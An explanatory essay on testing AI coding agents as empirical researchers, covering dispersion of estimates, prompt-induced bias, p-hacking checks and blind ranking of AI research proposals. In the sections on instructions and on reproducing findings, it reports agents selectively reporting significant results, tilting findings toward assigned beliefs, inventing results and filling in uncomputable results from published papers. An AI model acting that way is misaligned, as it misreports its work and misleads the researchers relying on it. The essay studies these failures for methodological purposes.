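In these figures, the AI estimates had a smaller IQR than the human ones for only three of the six hypotheses, although the paper's abstract describes "markedly lower dispersion" for AI. For clients' use of market orders, the AI spread was five times the human one. At least a tenth of the AI runs reported growth of 120% a year or more, while four fifths of the human teams' estimates were between −1.6% and 1.0%. Such runs may contain mistakes in units or scaling that would not trigger an error message.

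The stronger claim comes from a second set of figures, in which Huang and colleagues sorted every analysis into a standard list of analysis paths taken from the human study. The list gives a few common options for each decision, or fork, and a path takes one option at every fork. Market efficiency has seven forks with 2, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 5 options, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 paths. The human teams had described their own choices in a survey. For the AI runs, a separate session of GPT-5.2 classified the finished code, and the session that wrote the code was not given the list.

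Huang and colleagues then replaced each reported estimate with the result of the closest standard path. With these replacements, the AI spread was smaller than the human spread for all six hypotheses, but partly because the replacement inflated the human spread. The human IQR rose from 7.5 to 354 points for the realised spread, and from 21 to more than 60,000 for clients' trading revenue. Huang and colleagues suggest that teams may have tuned their handling of outliers to remove extreme values, which a standard path cannot reproduce. For the AI runs on market orders, the IQR fell from 4.1 to zero, so the list of forks leaves out whatever made those runs disagree. The standard paths show which choices AI makes, but the reported estimates are a better guide to how much the answers varied.

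### Where the AI's choices were narrower

For market efficiency, the choices differed as follows:

| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the start and end of the trading day | 24% | 0% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% |
| Work with daily figures | 32% | 1% |
| Work with annual figures | 45% | 75% |
| Fit a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
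| Measure efficiency with a variance ratio | 63% | 71% |

The last row refers to a test of whether prices follow a random walk, as they should in an efficient market. In a random walk, the variance of price changes grows in proportion to time, so the variance over ten minutes should be ten times the variance over one minute. The main alternative to comparing these variances is autocorrelation, which measures whether one price change helps predict the next. AI and people split between the two measures in similar proportions. They differed far more in how they cleaned the data and estimated the trend. The older OpenAI models o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made similar choices to GPT-5.2.

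A choice can separate AI from people only if it changes the estimate and the two groups make it at different rates. Huang and colleagues therefore multiplied the two differences:

contribution = (median with the choice − median without it) × (AI share − human share)

Fitting a straight-line trend was associated with a median 2.22 points higher, and AI analysts did it 64 percentage points more often than human teams, so its contribution was 2.22 × 0.64 = 1.4 points. Averaging relative changes was associated with a median 2.83 points lower, and AI analysts did it 58 percentage points less often, so its contribution was 1.6 points. Using the first method more often and the second less often is largely the same difference, so the two contributions should not be added together. They are also only associations, because teams that average relative changes may differ in other choices too. No other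 choice mattered nearly as much for the median.

The human habit of using relative changes was the worse choice here, at least with daily data. If a measure goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100, its relative changes are −50% and +100%, which average +25% even though the measure ended where it began. Compounding this error over a year of trading days gives an enormous number. The combination of daily data and relative changes produced much of the extreme tail in the human estimates, and no AI run combined the two. In a short summary of the work, Menkveld's *AI "Errors"* calls this a "benevolent" AI error. The paper counts any departure from the human distribution as an error, and this one is benevolent because it removes a bias.

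The data cleaning is harder to judge because the model never saw the trades, so it could not notice a strange value and remove it, as a person might. Huang and colleagues checked whether better researchers looked more like AI by comparing the AI runs with teams in the top quarter for credentials, reproducible code and peer ratings. The medians for these teams were close to those of the full human sample, but only eight teams qualified.

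### Claude agents on a US stock fund

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6) every trade and quote from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. The agents tested six hypotheses about market trends, only one of which (market efficiency) matched a hypothesis in the futures study. No human teams analysed the same data, so the experiment shows how AI analysts differ from one another and allows only a loose comparison with people.

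The agents disagreed most when the question was vague. When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents counted dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both results are right because the price of SPY roughly doubled over the decade, so the dollar value of trading could grow while the number of shares traded fell. The interquartile range (IQR) was 10.7 points across all 150 agents, but 0.25 among those who counted dollars and 0.11 among those who counted shares. The IQR was 0.43 for the quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), which the instructions defined exactly.

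The two models also tended to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while all of the Opus agents used variance ratios. Opus agents usually took logarithms before fitting a trend, and Sonnet agents usually didn't. The "AI spread" for such a question therefore depends on how many agents of each model the experimenter runs. With only Opus agents, there would have been no disagreement between autocorrelation and variance ratios.

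In other respects, the agents were as uniform as GPT-5.2. All 150 fitted a time trend by regression, and none averaged relative changes. The instructions may have encouraged this, because the agents were asked for the average change per year and given an example of a steady annual decline. About 85% of the agents did nothing about outliers even though they could see the data, which suggests that GPT-5.2's inability to see the data does not fully explain why it neglected data cleaning.

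### What happened when the agents saw other work

Gao and Xiao then gave each agent two written reviews from AI reviewers and let it revise its report. After that, each agent saw the five reports that the AI reviewers had rated highest and could revise again. The IQRs, in percentage points a year, were:

| Subject of the question | First report | After the reviews | After the top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
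| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The reviews changed many reports but did not bring them closer together. After reading the reviews, 42% of the agents changed the name of a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a point, but about as many moved away from the median as towards it.

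The top reports had a much larger effect, and the results for trading volume suggest that the agents were copying. The IQR for trading volume did not change, yet 91% of the agents switched to a different measure. Of the 90 agents that had measured volume in dollars, 78 switched to shares, and of the 60 that had used shares, 41 switched to dollars. Two of the top reports used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades, so agents could find an example to follow for either switch. A researcher who had a reason to use dollars would not normally switch to shares just because a well-rated paper used them.

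For price impact, four of the five top reports used the same measure, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%. The agents had collected no new evidence about which measure was better, even though their agreement looks like scientific consensus. AI reviewers had chosen the five reports, so any preference the reviewers had would also have spread to the agents.

The agents in such a test need separate workspaces, because Gao and Xiao saw agents look at each other's output in a trial run without them. All three rounds cost $1,558 in model fees, while the human futures study took an estimated 27 person-years.

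### Competence, habit or shared error

When AI estimates do cluster more tightly than human ones, the explanation most favorable to AI is that it makes fewer mistakes. This would explain why AI estimates lacked extreme values in both the DACA and futures studies, and why agents kept to the DACA design when some human teams did not. It is also consistent with Gao and Xiao's finding that agents agreed closely on well-defined questions and disagreed widely on vague ones, as careful analysts should. It fits less well with the AI runs that reported 120% annual growth in the use of market orders.

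Habit explains the choices that have several reasonable options. No principle of statistics says that every analyst should fit a straight-line trend or that none should drop the opening minutes of trading. When 158 runs all do the same thing there, their agreement makes the result look more certain than it is. The effect on an average can be large. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only this many independent analysts:

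n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, for example, 150 runs are worth about five independent analysts, and adding another thousand would hardly help.

AI analysts do not always make a narrower range of choices than people. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared 20 runs each of Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) with 20 of the 73 human teams that had studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The Claude runs fitted 1,058 statistical models in total, against 359 for Codex and 342 for the human teams. Much of this reflects single analysts trying many variations rather than disagreement between analysts, so the similarity of the models is a better comparison than their number. Alizadeh and colleagues measured similarity as the share of all the choices made in either of two models that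 were made in both. For a typical pair, this was about 0.45 among the human teams' models and among Claude's, but 0.70 among Codex's, which means that Claude's models were as varied as people's and Codex's were much more uniform.

The two agents still shared some habits. A typical Claude model was closer to a Codex model (0.55) than to a human one (0.38). Both agents rarely included Eastern European countries, while a quarter of the human teams did, and half of Claude's runs kept to the 13 countries of an earlier published study. Both agents' estimates broadly matched the human ones on four of the seven outcomes. On an index that combined several survey questions, both agents differed from people in the same direction, and Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the index from a more uniform set of questions than people did. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic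 Garden of Forking Paths* that assigning agents opposing beliefs was enough to push their estimates apart, so the spread of a model's estimates under one neutral prompt can change under another.

The worst case is that the runs agree because they all make the same mistake. Gao and Xiao point to a possible example in two of their questions, which require working out whether a buyer or a seller started each trade. The usual method for this performs poorly on a fund that trades as fast as SPY. None of the 150 agents checked how well the method had worked, or whether their estimates for three related measures roughly added up, as they should. RM Compare makes a similar point about the DACA task, where a wrong assumption in the prescribed design would have produced tightly grouped wrong answers.

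The spread of estimates alone can't show whether the agents agree because of competence, shared error or habit, but small changes to the task could. An organiser could run a placebo test by giving the agents a false start date for DACA, several years before the real one. A tight cluster around zero would favour competence, while a tight cluster anywhere else would be a shared error. To detect habit, the organiser could require the agents to use options that AI usually ignores. If the estimate then moved a lot, the original cluster was too narrow.

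### Why the human median can be wrong

A median cancels errors only if they differ from team to team. In the earlier factory-closure example, the true effect was 1 point, but comparing the region with its neighbour gave 3. If 146 teams all made that comparison, their median would be close to 3 and their IQR could be tiny. An AI analyst that had learned from the same textbooks would match the median and also be wrong by about 2 points.

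The DACA estimates have the same weakness. Eligibility depended partly on age, so a team might compare eligible people with slightly older immigrants. If younger people would have moved into full-time work faster even without DACA, every team that made this comparison would overstate the program's effect. A flawed method can also be popular, as in the futures study, where averaging relative changes was the most common choice among the human teams.

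The DACA and futures tasks also supplied the question and the data. DACA's first stage was the most open of them, but its instructions still named the policy and explained who was eligible, so the analyst did not have to find the natural experiment. An AI analyst that gets close to the human median can do what a typical team does from that point on, but it has not shown that it could find a natural experiment. Getting close to the median also doesn't show whether experts would find its design credible. Grundl's ranking comes closer to measuring that, but all the judges were AI models rather than economists.

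## Testing whether the instructions decide the finding

An AI analyst can get a result near the human median using a design that looks sound, yet have chosen that design because it gave the answer the instructions hinted at. Suppose the council asks for an evaluation of its training course and calls the course a great success. The analyst compares the region with its neighbour and gets 3 points, then tries a region further away and gets 6. Both comparisons may be defensible, and a report that mentions only the second would probably pass review. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) treats this as a problem of integrity, the subject of research on p-hacking and motivated reasoning, and separates it from intelligence, the subject of research on good methods. The tests described so far mostly measure intelligence.

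### How a search produces a false finding

Selective reporting means running several analyses and choosing which to publish based on their results. P-hacking is the form in which an analyst keeps changing the analysis until the p-value drops below a threshold, usually 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true effect. An analyst can do either in good faith, believing that the chosen analysis was the right one all along.

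At the 5% level, one test in twenty of a nonexistent effect comes out significant. An analyst who tries 20 independent specifications therefore has this chance of at least one false positive:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

If only a positive effect counts, the chance is 1 − 0.975^20, or 40%. Specifications run on the same data overlap, so the real figures for 20 attempts are lower, but an AI analyst can easily make far more than 20.

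In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98%. The request encourages agents to search for a significant result, so these rates are little evidence of how they behave when someone asks a specific question. The agents sometimes corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but this didn't fix the problem, because which tests they counted also depended on the data.

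### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

Miao and colleagues tested a much weaker hint than a request for something compelling. They gave each agent a paragraph stating a belief, then told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously, using their best judgement. The four questions were how immigration influences attitudes to welfare, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether body mass index depends on the balance between two groups of gut bacteria. Each question had two opposing beliefs, with 20 agents per belief, all running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, with the earlier results in view, and picked one of the 100 models for its report.

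The reported effects moved towards the assigned beliefs on all four questions. For immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams whose views on immigration were on record. The pro- and anti-immigration teams' average estimates were 0.028 apart, and the agents' were 0.020 apart, or 72% of the human gap. The gap in statistical significance was about nine times larger among the agents than among the human teams.

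According to the logs, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and their final choice widened the gap further. In one case, two agents got similar negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added controls for those differences, which is a legitimate step. The anti-immigration agent wouldn't have added them, because the estimates already supported its position.

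Pro-immigration agents were also more likely to measure immigration by yearly arrivals, which tends to give positive estimates, and less likely to use the total number of immigrants, which tends to give negative ones. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained. The agents' beliefs could therefore produce opposing findings even when the data contained no such relationship, although the gap was less than half as large as with the real data.

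An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. For a sample of 40, three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields each judged a summary of the analysis, and a majority passed 31 (78%). This doesn't establish that the 31 were sound, because the human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). No reviewer could have spotted the selection, because the summary described one model and left out the other 99.

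### Telling the agent what to find

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) distinguished telling an agent how plausible a hypothesis is from telling it to look for support. Their agents analysed three datasets, with the estimand fixed in advance, to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance lengthens programming tasks, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. One prompt was neutral, one called the hypothesis plausible, one called it implausible, and two pushed the agent, mildly or strongly, towards confirming it.

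The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongest push than with the most sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

An AI auditor read the full record of every run, including the code and intermediate results, and removed those with invented results, the wrong estimand or other serious faults. It rejected 21 to 23% of runs under the three milder prompts, but 53% and 57% under the two that pushed for confirmation. This auditor caught much more than Miao and colleagues' reviewers did, probably because it had access to the record, though the prompts were also cruder and the models older (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models). Removing the bad runs narrowed the gap between prompts but did not close it. The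 auditor was Sonnet 4.5, so it may have missed faults it shared with the analysts.

Miao and colleagues cite this study alongside *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, by Hall and five co-authors. They summarise the two as showing that explicit pressure can get agents to inflate their estimates, while a directional hint alone moves them only modestly.

Alizadeh and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on the immigration data that 73 human teams had analysed. One version of the prompt gave the agent an anti-immigration belief. Another told it to favour results that supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They then counted how many of 20 runs concluded that the hypothesis was right:

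| Prompt | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Anti-immigration belief | 5 | 4 |
| Told to favour supporting results | 18 | 5 |

Claude Code's verdicts flipped under the third prompt, but its estimates hardly changed. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the range of chance. The change was in how it drew conclusions from the estimates. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had written down beforehand, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be negative and significant. Under the third prompt, only two conclusions did. Twelve of the 20 plans had no rule, and at least ten of those runs declared support. Codex seldom wrote down a rule under any prompt and mostly kept to its original verdict, so a missing rule alone doesn't explain the difference between the agents.

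The belief on its own moved neither agent's average estimate, which was −0.008 standard deviations with the neutral prompt and −0.007 with the belief. This appears to contradict Miao and colleagues, who used much of the same survey data, partly because the two teams measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every model that a run fitted, so an agent could feature its most convenient result without shifting the average. Miao and colleagues looked only at the result the agent chose. They also compared two opposite beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none.

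But the average models in Miao and colleagues' later rounds had also diverged, before any final choice. The most likely reason is that their agents had to search for ten rounds, and the belief could influence the next step in each round. Nobody has tested this by giving the same AI model one round and then ten, an experiment that would take few resources.

### People do it too

If an AI analyst's findings shift under different framings, that counts against it only if a competent researcher's would shift less, and the evidence on people is mixed. Alizadeh and colleagues sorted the human immigration teams by their views. The most anti-immigration third had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the middle third, but the same number of teams in each group, two of 24, declared support. Bertran and colleagues point out that the original reports on the immigration and football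 data showed only a weak link between analysts' prior beliefs and their findings. The pattern that the agents reproduced emerged only in a later reanalysis of the immigration data. People also choose their own beliefs, so anti-immigration teams may differ from the others in training or discipline as well, whereas an experimenter can assign beliefs to agents at random.

Published work offers stronger evidence of selection. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistical methods reported only null findings in their abstracts. Journals do some of this selection, so not all of it is p-hacking.

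Miao and colleagues propose a measure, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could reasonably have run:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 10 of 1,000 reasonable analyses of the training course gave 6 points or more, a report of 6 points would have an m-value of 0.02. For the immigration question, the comparison set was 4,392 agent-written analyses that had passed AI review, at a total cost of about $100. About 5% of results drawn at random from that set would have an m-value below 0.05. Among the human teams, 13.5% of all results and 40% of statistically significant results had m-values that low. Among the agents' statistically significant results, 16.7% did.

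People look more selective than AI on this measure, but the measure is based on AI analyses. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that never appeared in the agents' analyses. A team that included Eastern Europe, which agents rarely include, could get an extreme m-value for being thorough, so I would not read the 40% as a rate of p-hacking.

### Running the check

In the basic experiment, the tester keeps the data, question, model and budget the same, changes a sentence or two of the instructions, and runs the agent many times under each version. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar design to study flattery in chatbots. They wrote prompts with the same content and varied whether the user asked a question, stated a belief or expressed a conviction. For an AI analyst, the minimum is a neutral version and two with opposite hints, because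 comparing only one hint with the neutral version can miss a shift in the findings in the other direction. Explicit pressure to find a result belongs in a separate condition. Ordinary users often drop hints, and a test that combined hints with explicit pressure would not show which one the agent had resisted.

The result to report is the shift:

shift = median estimate with a hopeful hint − median estimate with a sceptical hint

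Suppose the training-course estimates have a median of 4.5 points when the council sounds hopeful and 2 when it sounds sceptical. If repeated runs under the neutral prompt have an interquartile range of 1 point, this 2.5-point shift is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. The tester should calculate the shift for the estimate each agent puts forward as its main result, and again for all the models it fitted, since Alizadeh and colleagues' approach would miss a biased final choice. The tester should also report verdicts separately, because estimates alone can look fine, as Claude Code's did.

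Twenty runs per prompt are too few to tell whether the prompt changes the finding. Claude Code went from two supporting runs to five when it was given a belief, but that increase could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 25%, a study would need about 100 runs per prompt. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, testing three prompts would cost about $500.

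Shuffled data make a useful extra condition, because there the right answer is zero and any gap between hints has to come from the agent's choices. Gunsilius and colleagues offer another check, which needs no change to the prompt. They rerun the agent on random subsamples of the data and see whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis happens to look significant. The corrected p-value is

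corrected p = p × λ, where λ = P(agent picks this analysis | its p-value is p or lower) / P(agent picks this analysis)

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.04. It picks the same analysis in 60% of the subsamples where the p-value is 0.04 or lower and in 30% of the others. With no true effect, p-values that low would occur in 4% of subsamples, so the agent would pick this analysis at an overall rate of 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.312. That makes λ = 0.6 / 0.312 = 1.92 and the corrected p-value 1.92 × 0.04 = 0.077, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to about 5%. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still had a λ of 2.42.

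The method assumes that agents describe their analyses truthfully, and it doesn't yet cover time series or spatial data. It also can't detect a bias that leads to the same choice on every subsample. If an agent always counts total immigrants because someone told it that immigration is harmful, λ would be 1 and the correction would do nothing. Changing the hint would expose this bias. The two checks catch different faults, so a tester with the budget should run both.

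Finished papers are poor evidence of how an AI agent reached its finding. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether AI agents p-hack by examining 651 papers they had written without human guidance. One AI system collected the papers and another analysed them. A pile of p-values just under 0.05 would be suspicious, but a tester would need the agents' logs to see which analyses they ran and dropped.

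The shift should appear next to the quality score, because the score can improve while the agent becomes less trustworthy. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* reports that a prompt nudging agents towards the published results raised Codex's accuracy on individual tasks from 62% to 74% and left Claude Code's at about 94%. Under the same prompt, both agents used numbers from the published paper to fill in results for an analysis that they had earlier correctly said could not be completed.

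All these experiments gave the agent its data, so it could skew the measurement or the controls but had little scope to switch to another natural experiment. In a fully open-ended task, it could try both the age cutoff and the mailing, then report whichever gave the more welcome answer. Making the agent commit to a design before it sees any outcomes should prevent most of this, since Miao and colleagues' agents barely differed until they saw results. The tester would still have to vary the hint at the design stage and check whether the agent chooses a different comparison region for a hopeful council than for a sceptical one.

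## Blind ranking of AI and human research proposals

When an AI analyst chooses its own question, the test builder has no reference design to mark it against and no human teams working on the same problem. The builder can still have each grader read one proposal by an AI model and one by a researcher, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one on a stated criterion. This tests the claim about what experts find credible more directly than the earlier scores do, but the result also depends on who the experts are, how long they spend reading and whether they agree with each other.

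### What a win rate measures

Suppose an AI model and a researcher each propose a way to find out whether the training course worked. The model wants to compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for places, and the researcher wants to compare the region with its neighbour. If graders judge 40 pairs like this, and the model wins 22, loses 14 and ties 4, then

win rate = (wins + half the ties) / comparisons = (22 + 2) / 40 = 60%

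A 50% win rate means graders choose the model's proposals as often as the researcher's. This would happen if the proposals were equally good, or if the graders chose at random.

A win rate measures how often one side is better, not by how much. A model could win nearly every comparison by a small margin, or win with bad designs because the other side's were worse. Steady progress can also look like a sudden leap, because a win rate changes slowly when one side nearly always wins and quickly when the two are close.

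The margin of error depends mostly on the number of proposals. If a model writes 15 proposals and graders judge each one once, a win rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 25 points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) = 0.25). Having ten graders judge each of the 15 proposals would narrow the margin, but not as much as having 150 separate proposals, because most of the graders would vote against an unusually weak proposal.

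### SnyderBench

The best-known test of this kind in political science is SnyderBench, which Hall and Myers published in November 2026. They named it after James Snyder, a political economist who supervised Hall's doctorate and often coauthors papers with him. They restricted it to causal studies of American politics that use observational data, because they doubted that a single measure of quality could cover a field that also includes surveys, history and law.

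They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose a study that paired an important causal question with a credible design. Each model did this 15 times, and the 285 attempts produced more than 260 usable proposals. Graders then compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers. Some graders were doctoral candidates in American politics and others were AI judges. They answered two questions about each pair:

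- On identification, which design would more convincingly answer its own research question?
- On contribution, which proposal would add more to what political scientists understand about something that matters in American politics, assuming nobody knew the answers yet?

The first question lets a good design win even if its research question is dull. The second is meant to stop graders from penalising Snyder for questions that his own papers have since answered. (The post also describes graders as assuming that the answers "were already known", which would have the opposite effect and is presumably a slip.)

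The win rates for the newest models come from a news report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026), *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*:

| Models | Design | Question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9% | Not above 50% |
| Others from before 2026 | Almost all below 50% | None above 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93% | Not above 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Close to 93% | Not above 50% |
| Newest Anthropic models | Above 50%, but a little behind OpenAI's | Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly above 50% |

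According to Hall and Myers, the early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which does not remove selection bias. From January 2026, almost all the new models beat Snyder's published designs by looking for natural experiments, the skill that AI was usually argued to lack.

The results on questions are much weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on design, did worse on questions than some cheaper models. Claude Fable 5.1's success may be partly luck, since the newer Fable 5.2 did not clearly beat Snyder. If ten models were all exactly as good as Snyder, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of them looked significantly better at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.975^10).

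### Would the designs work?

Snyder's designs had to work with the data he could get, but a model's proposal doesn't have to. It might rely on a court ruling that took effect two years after the date given in the proposal, or on close elections so rare that the estimate would be useless.

Blind reviewers may overrate AI proposals relative to human ones, as they did in earlier research. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and to review human and AI ideas blind. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out the ideas. Scores for the AI ideas then fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure and ended up slightly lower, though the final difference was not statistically significant.

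Those ideas came from models that are now more than two years old, and newer evidence is more favourable to AI. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem in AI research, and a separate coding agent runs them. The score depends on the outcome, so an attractive plan that fails gets no credit. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power to match the best human expert on each task (a multiplier of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, a model in TasteVal sees each result before it designs the next experiment, whereas a political scientist studying an old election cannot rerun it with a better cutoff.

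The apparent pace of progress on TasteVal also depends heavily on the measure. Since December 2025, the models' advantage in computing power has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores show no such acceleration.

An easy safeguard for a test like SnyderBench would be to check the facts behind each design before grading. A research assistant could spend an hour on each proposal, checking whether the law existed, when it took effect and whether anyone can get the data. The report could then give two win rates, one for all the proposals and one that counts any proposal with an imaginary natural experiment as a loss.

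Graders who know the setting would catch some of these errors themselves. Bao and Evans (2026) had 6,749 preprint authors rate hypotheses that AI models had generated from puzzles in the raters' own papers. But experts who know this much are hard to keep blind. The reviewers in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* had spent months on the same questions as the agents. They knew that the papers they were judging were AI-generated, and the article acknowledges that they might have preferred their own approach. The study also covered only two papers.

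### Was it a fair comparison?

Before writing, the models read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, which Hall and Myers supplied to show them what good taste looks like. A model could borrow the style of those papers, or even adapt one of their natural experiments to a new outcome. The summaries do not explain the improvement between generations if GPT-4, which won only 9% of the time, also read them. But they may have raised every model's score, and a run without them would show by how much.

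Condensing the papers probably hurt Snyder, because a full paper can spend ten pages showing that a design is sound, and a summary leaves out most of that. The models' proposals lost nothing because they were written for a short format.

The age of the papers is a bigger problem. The instruction to assume that nobody knows the answers keeps old questions from being penalized, but old designs can still look dated. Political scientists now expect natural experiments where they once accepted a regression with controls, and a 2026 model was trained on decades of methods research published after some of Snyder's papers. A model that beats a paper from the 1990s might not beat what Snyder would propose today. Hall and Myers say they would love to test the models against ideas he hasn't published yet, which would address this objection and also rule out the possibility that the models had read the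 studies.

The choice of highly cited papers may also explain part of the gap between design and question. Researchers often cite a paper because it asked an important question first, even when later studies use better designs. A sample of highly cited papers therefore tends to have excellent questions and more ordinary designs, so a model that was equally good at both would do better on design. In any case, Snyder's questions are hard to beat, so a model that loses to him on questions could still match the competent researcher in the claim.

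Hall and Myers chose as graders doctoral candidates who did not know Snyder's work well, because anyone who recognised a paper would no longer be judging blind. But doctoral candidates have seen fewer designs fail than journal editors have, and may be more easily impressed by a clever design. The AI judges also preferred the new models' designs, which is only mildly reassuring given the problems with AI judges described below.

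The rise from 9% to 93% is better supported than the victory over Snyder, because the age of the papers and the inexperience of the graders affected the old and new models alike.

### Agreement between graders

Two graders who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs, so a raw agreement rate makes graders look more consistent than they are. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

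κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders judge 20 pairs of proposals about the training course. Both choose the AI's proposal in 9 pairs and both choose the researcher's in 5. They split on the other 6, with each grader choosing the AI's proposal in 3. The observed agreement is 14 / 20 = 0.70. Each grader chose the AI's proposal in 12 of the 20 pairs, so by chance they would both choose it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both choose the researcher's in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a total chance agreement of 52%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.38, much lower than the observed agreement of 0.70.

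Hall and Myers report that their human graders showed no consistent agreement about the quality of questions. This is compatible with the finding that graders preferred Snyder's questions. If two graders each independently choose Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, they will agree on 58% of pairs (0.49 + 0.09) and their kappa will be zero. Both generally prefer his questions, but they don't agree on which of the AI's questions are the exceptions. The average win rate would still be meaningful in that case, but nobody could use the verdicts to pick out the AI's best questions, and small differences between models would depend on who graded them.

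Kappa can understate agreement when nearly every verdict goes the same way. Two graders who each chose GPT-6.2 Astra's design 93% of the time would agree on 87% of pairs by chance, so their kappa could be near zero even though they shared a strong preference. A test builder should therefore report the win rate, raw agreement and kappa together.

Hall and Myers offer two explanations for the weak results on questions. The models may not have learned what makes a question important, or the quality of a question may not be a meaningful target in a field like political science. They suggest that a good question could be what Alex Imas might call a "relational good", something people value because a human made it. The blind design counts against this idea, since graders who can't tell who wrote a question can't favor it for having a human author, unless the style gives the author away. Showing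 the same proposals to new graders with the labels "AI" and "human" assigned at random would be an easy way to test the idea.

Low agreement does not prove that there is nothing to agree about, because some of it comes from hasty reading. The most detailed evidence on this comes from AI safety research. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of people in a different discussion pair, so that nobody could agree simply because one partner had persuaded the other. With two options and no reason to favour either, chance agreement is 50%, which gives these approximate kappas:

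| Preferences included | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 0.06 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | −0.02 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 0.18 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 0.36 |
| Final benchmark, which also requires a clear gap in scores | 77% | 0.54 |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Agreement rose only among the preferences that researchers still felt strongly about after talking, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons between proposals on the same topic. A test builder can use the same filter to get reliable verdicts, but it discards most of the close calls. A test of whether AI matches good researchers will consist largely of such cases.

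More reading time might also help. The schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, which a reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected was too little for a considered opinion. Judging an identification strategy properly could easily take an hour.

### How reliable are AI judges?

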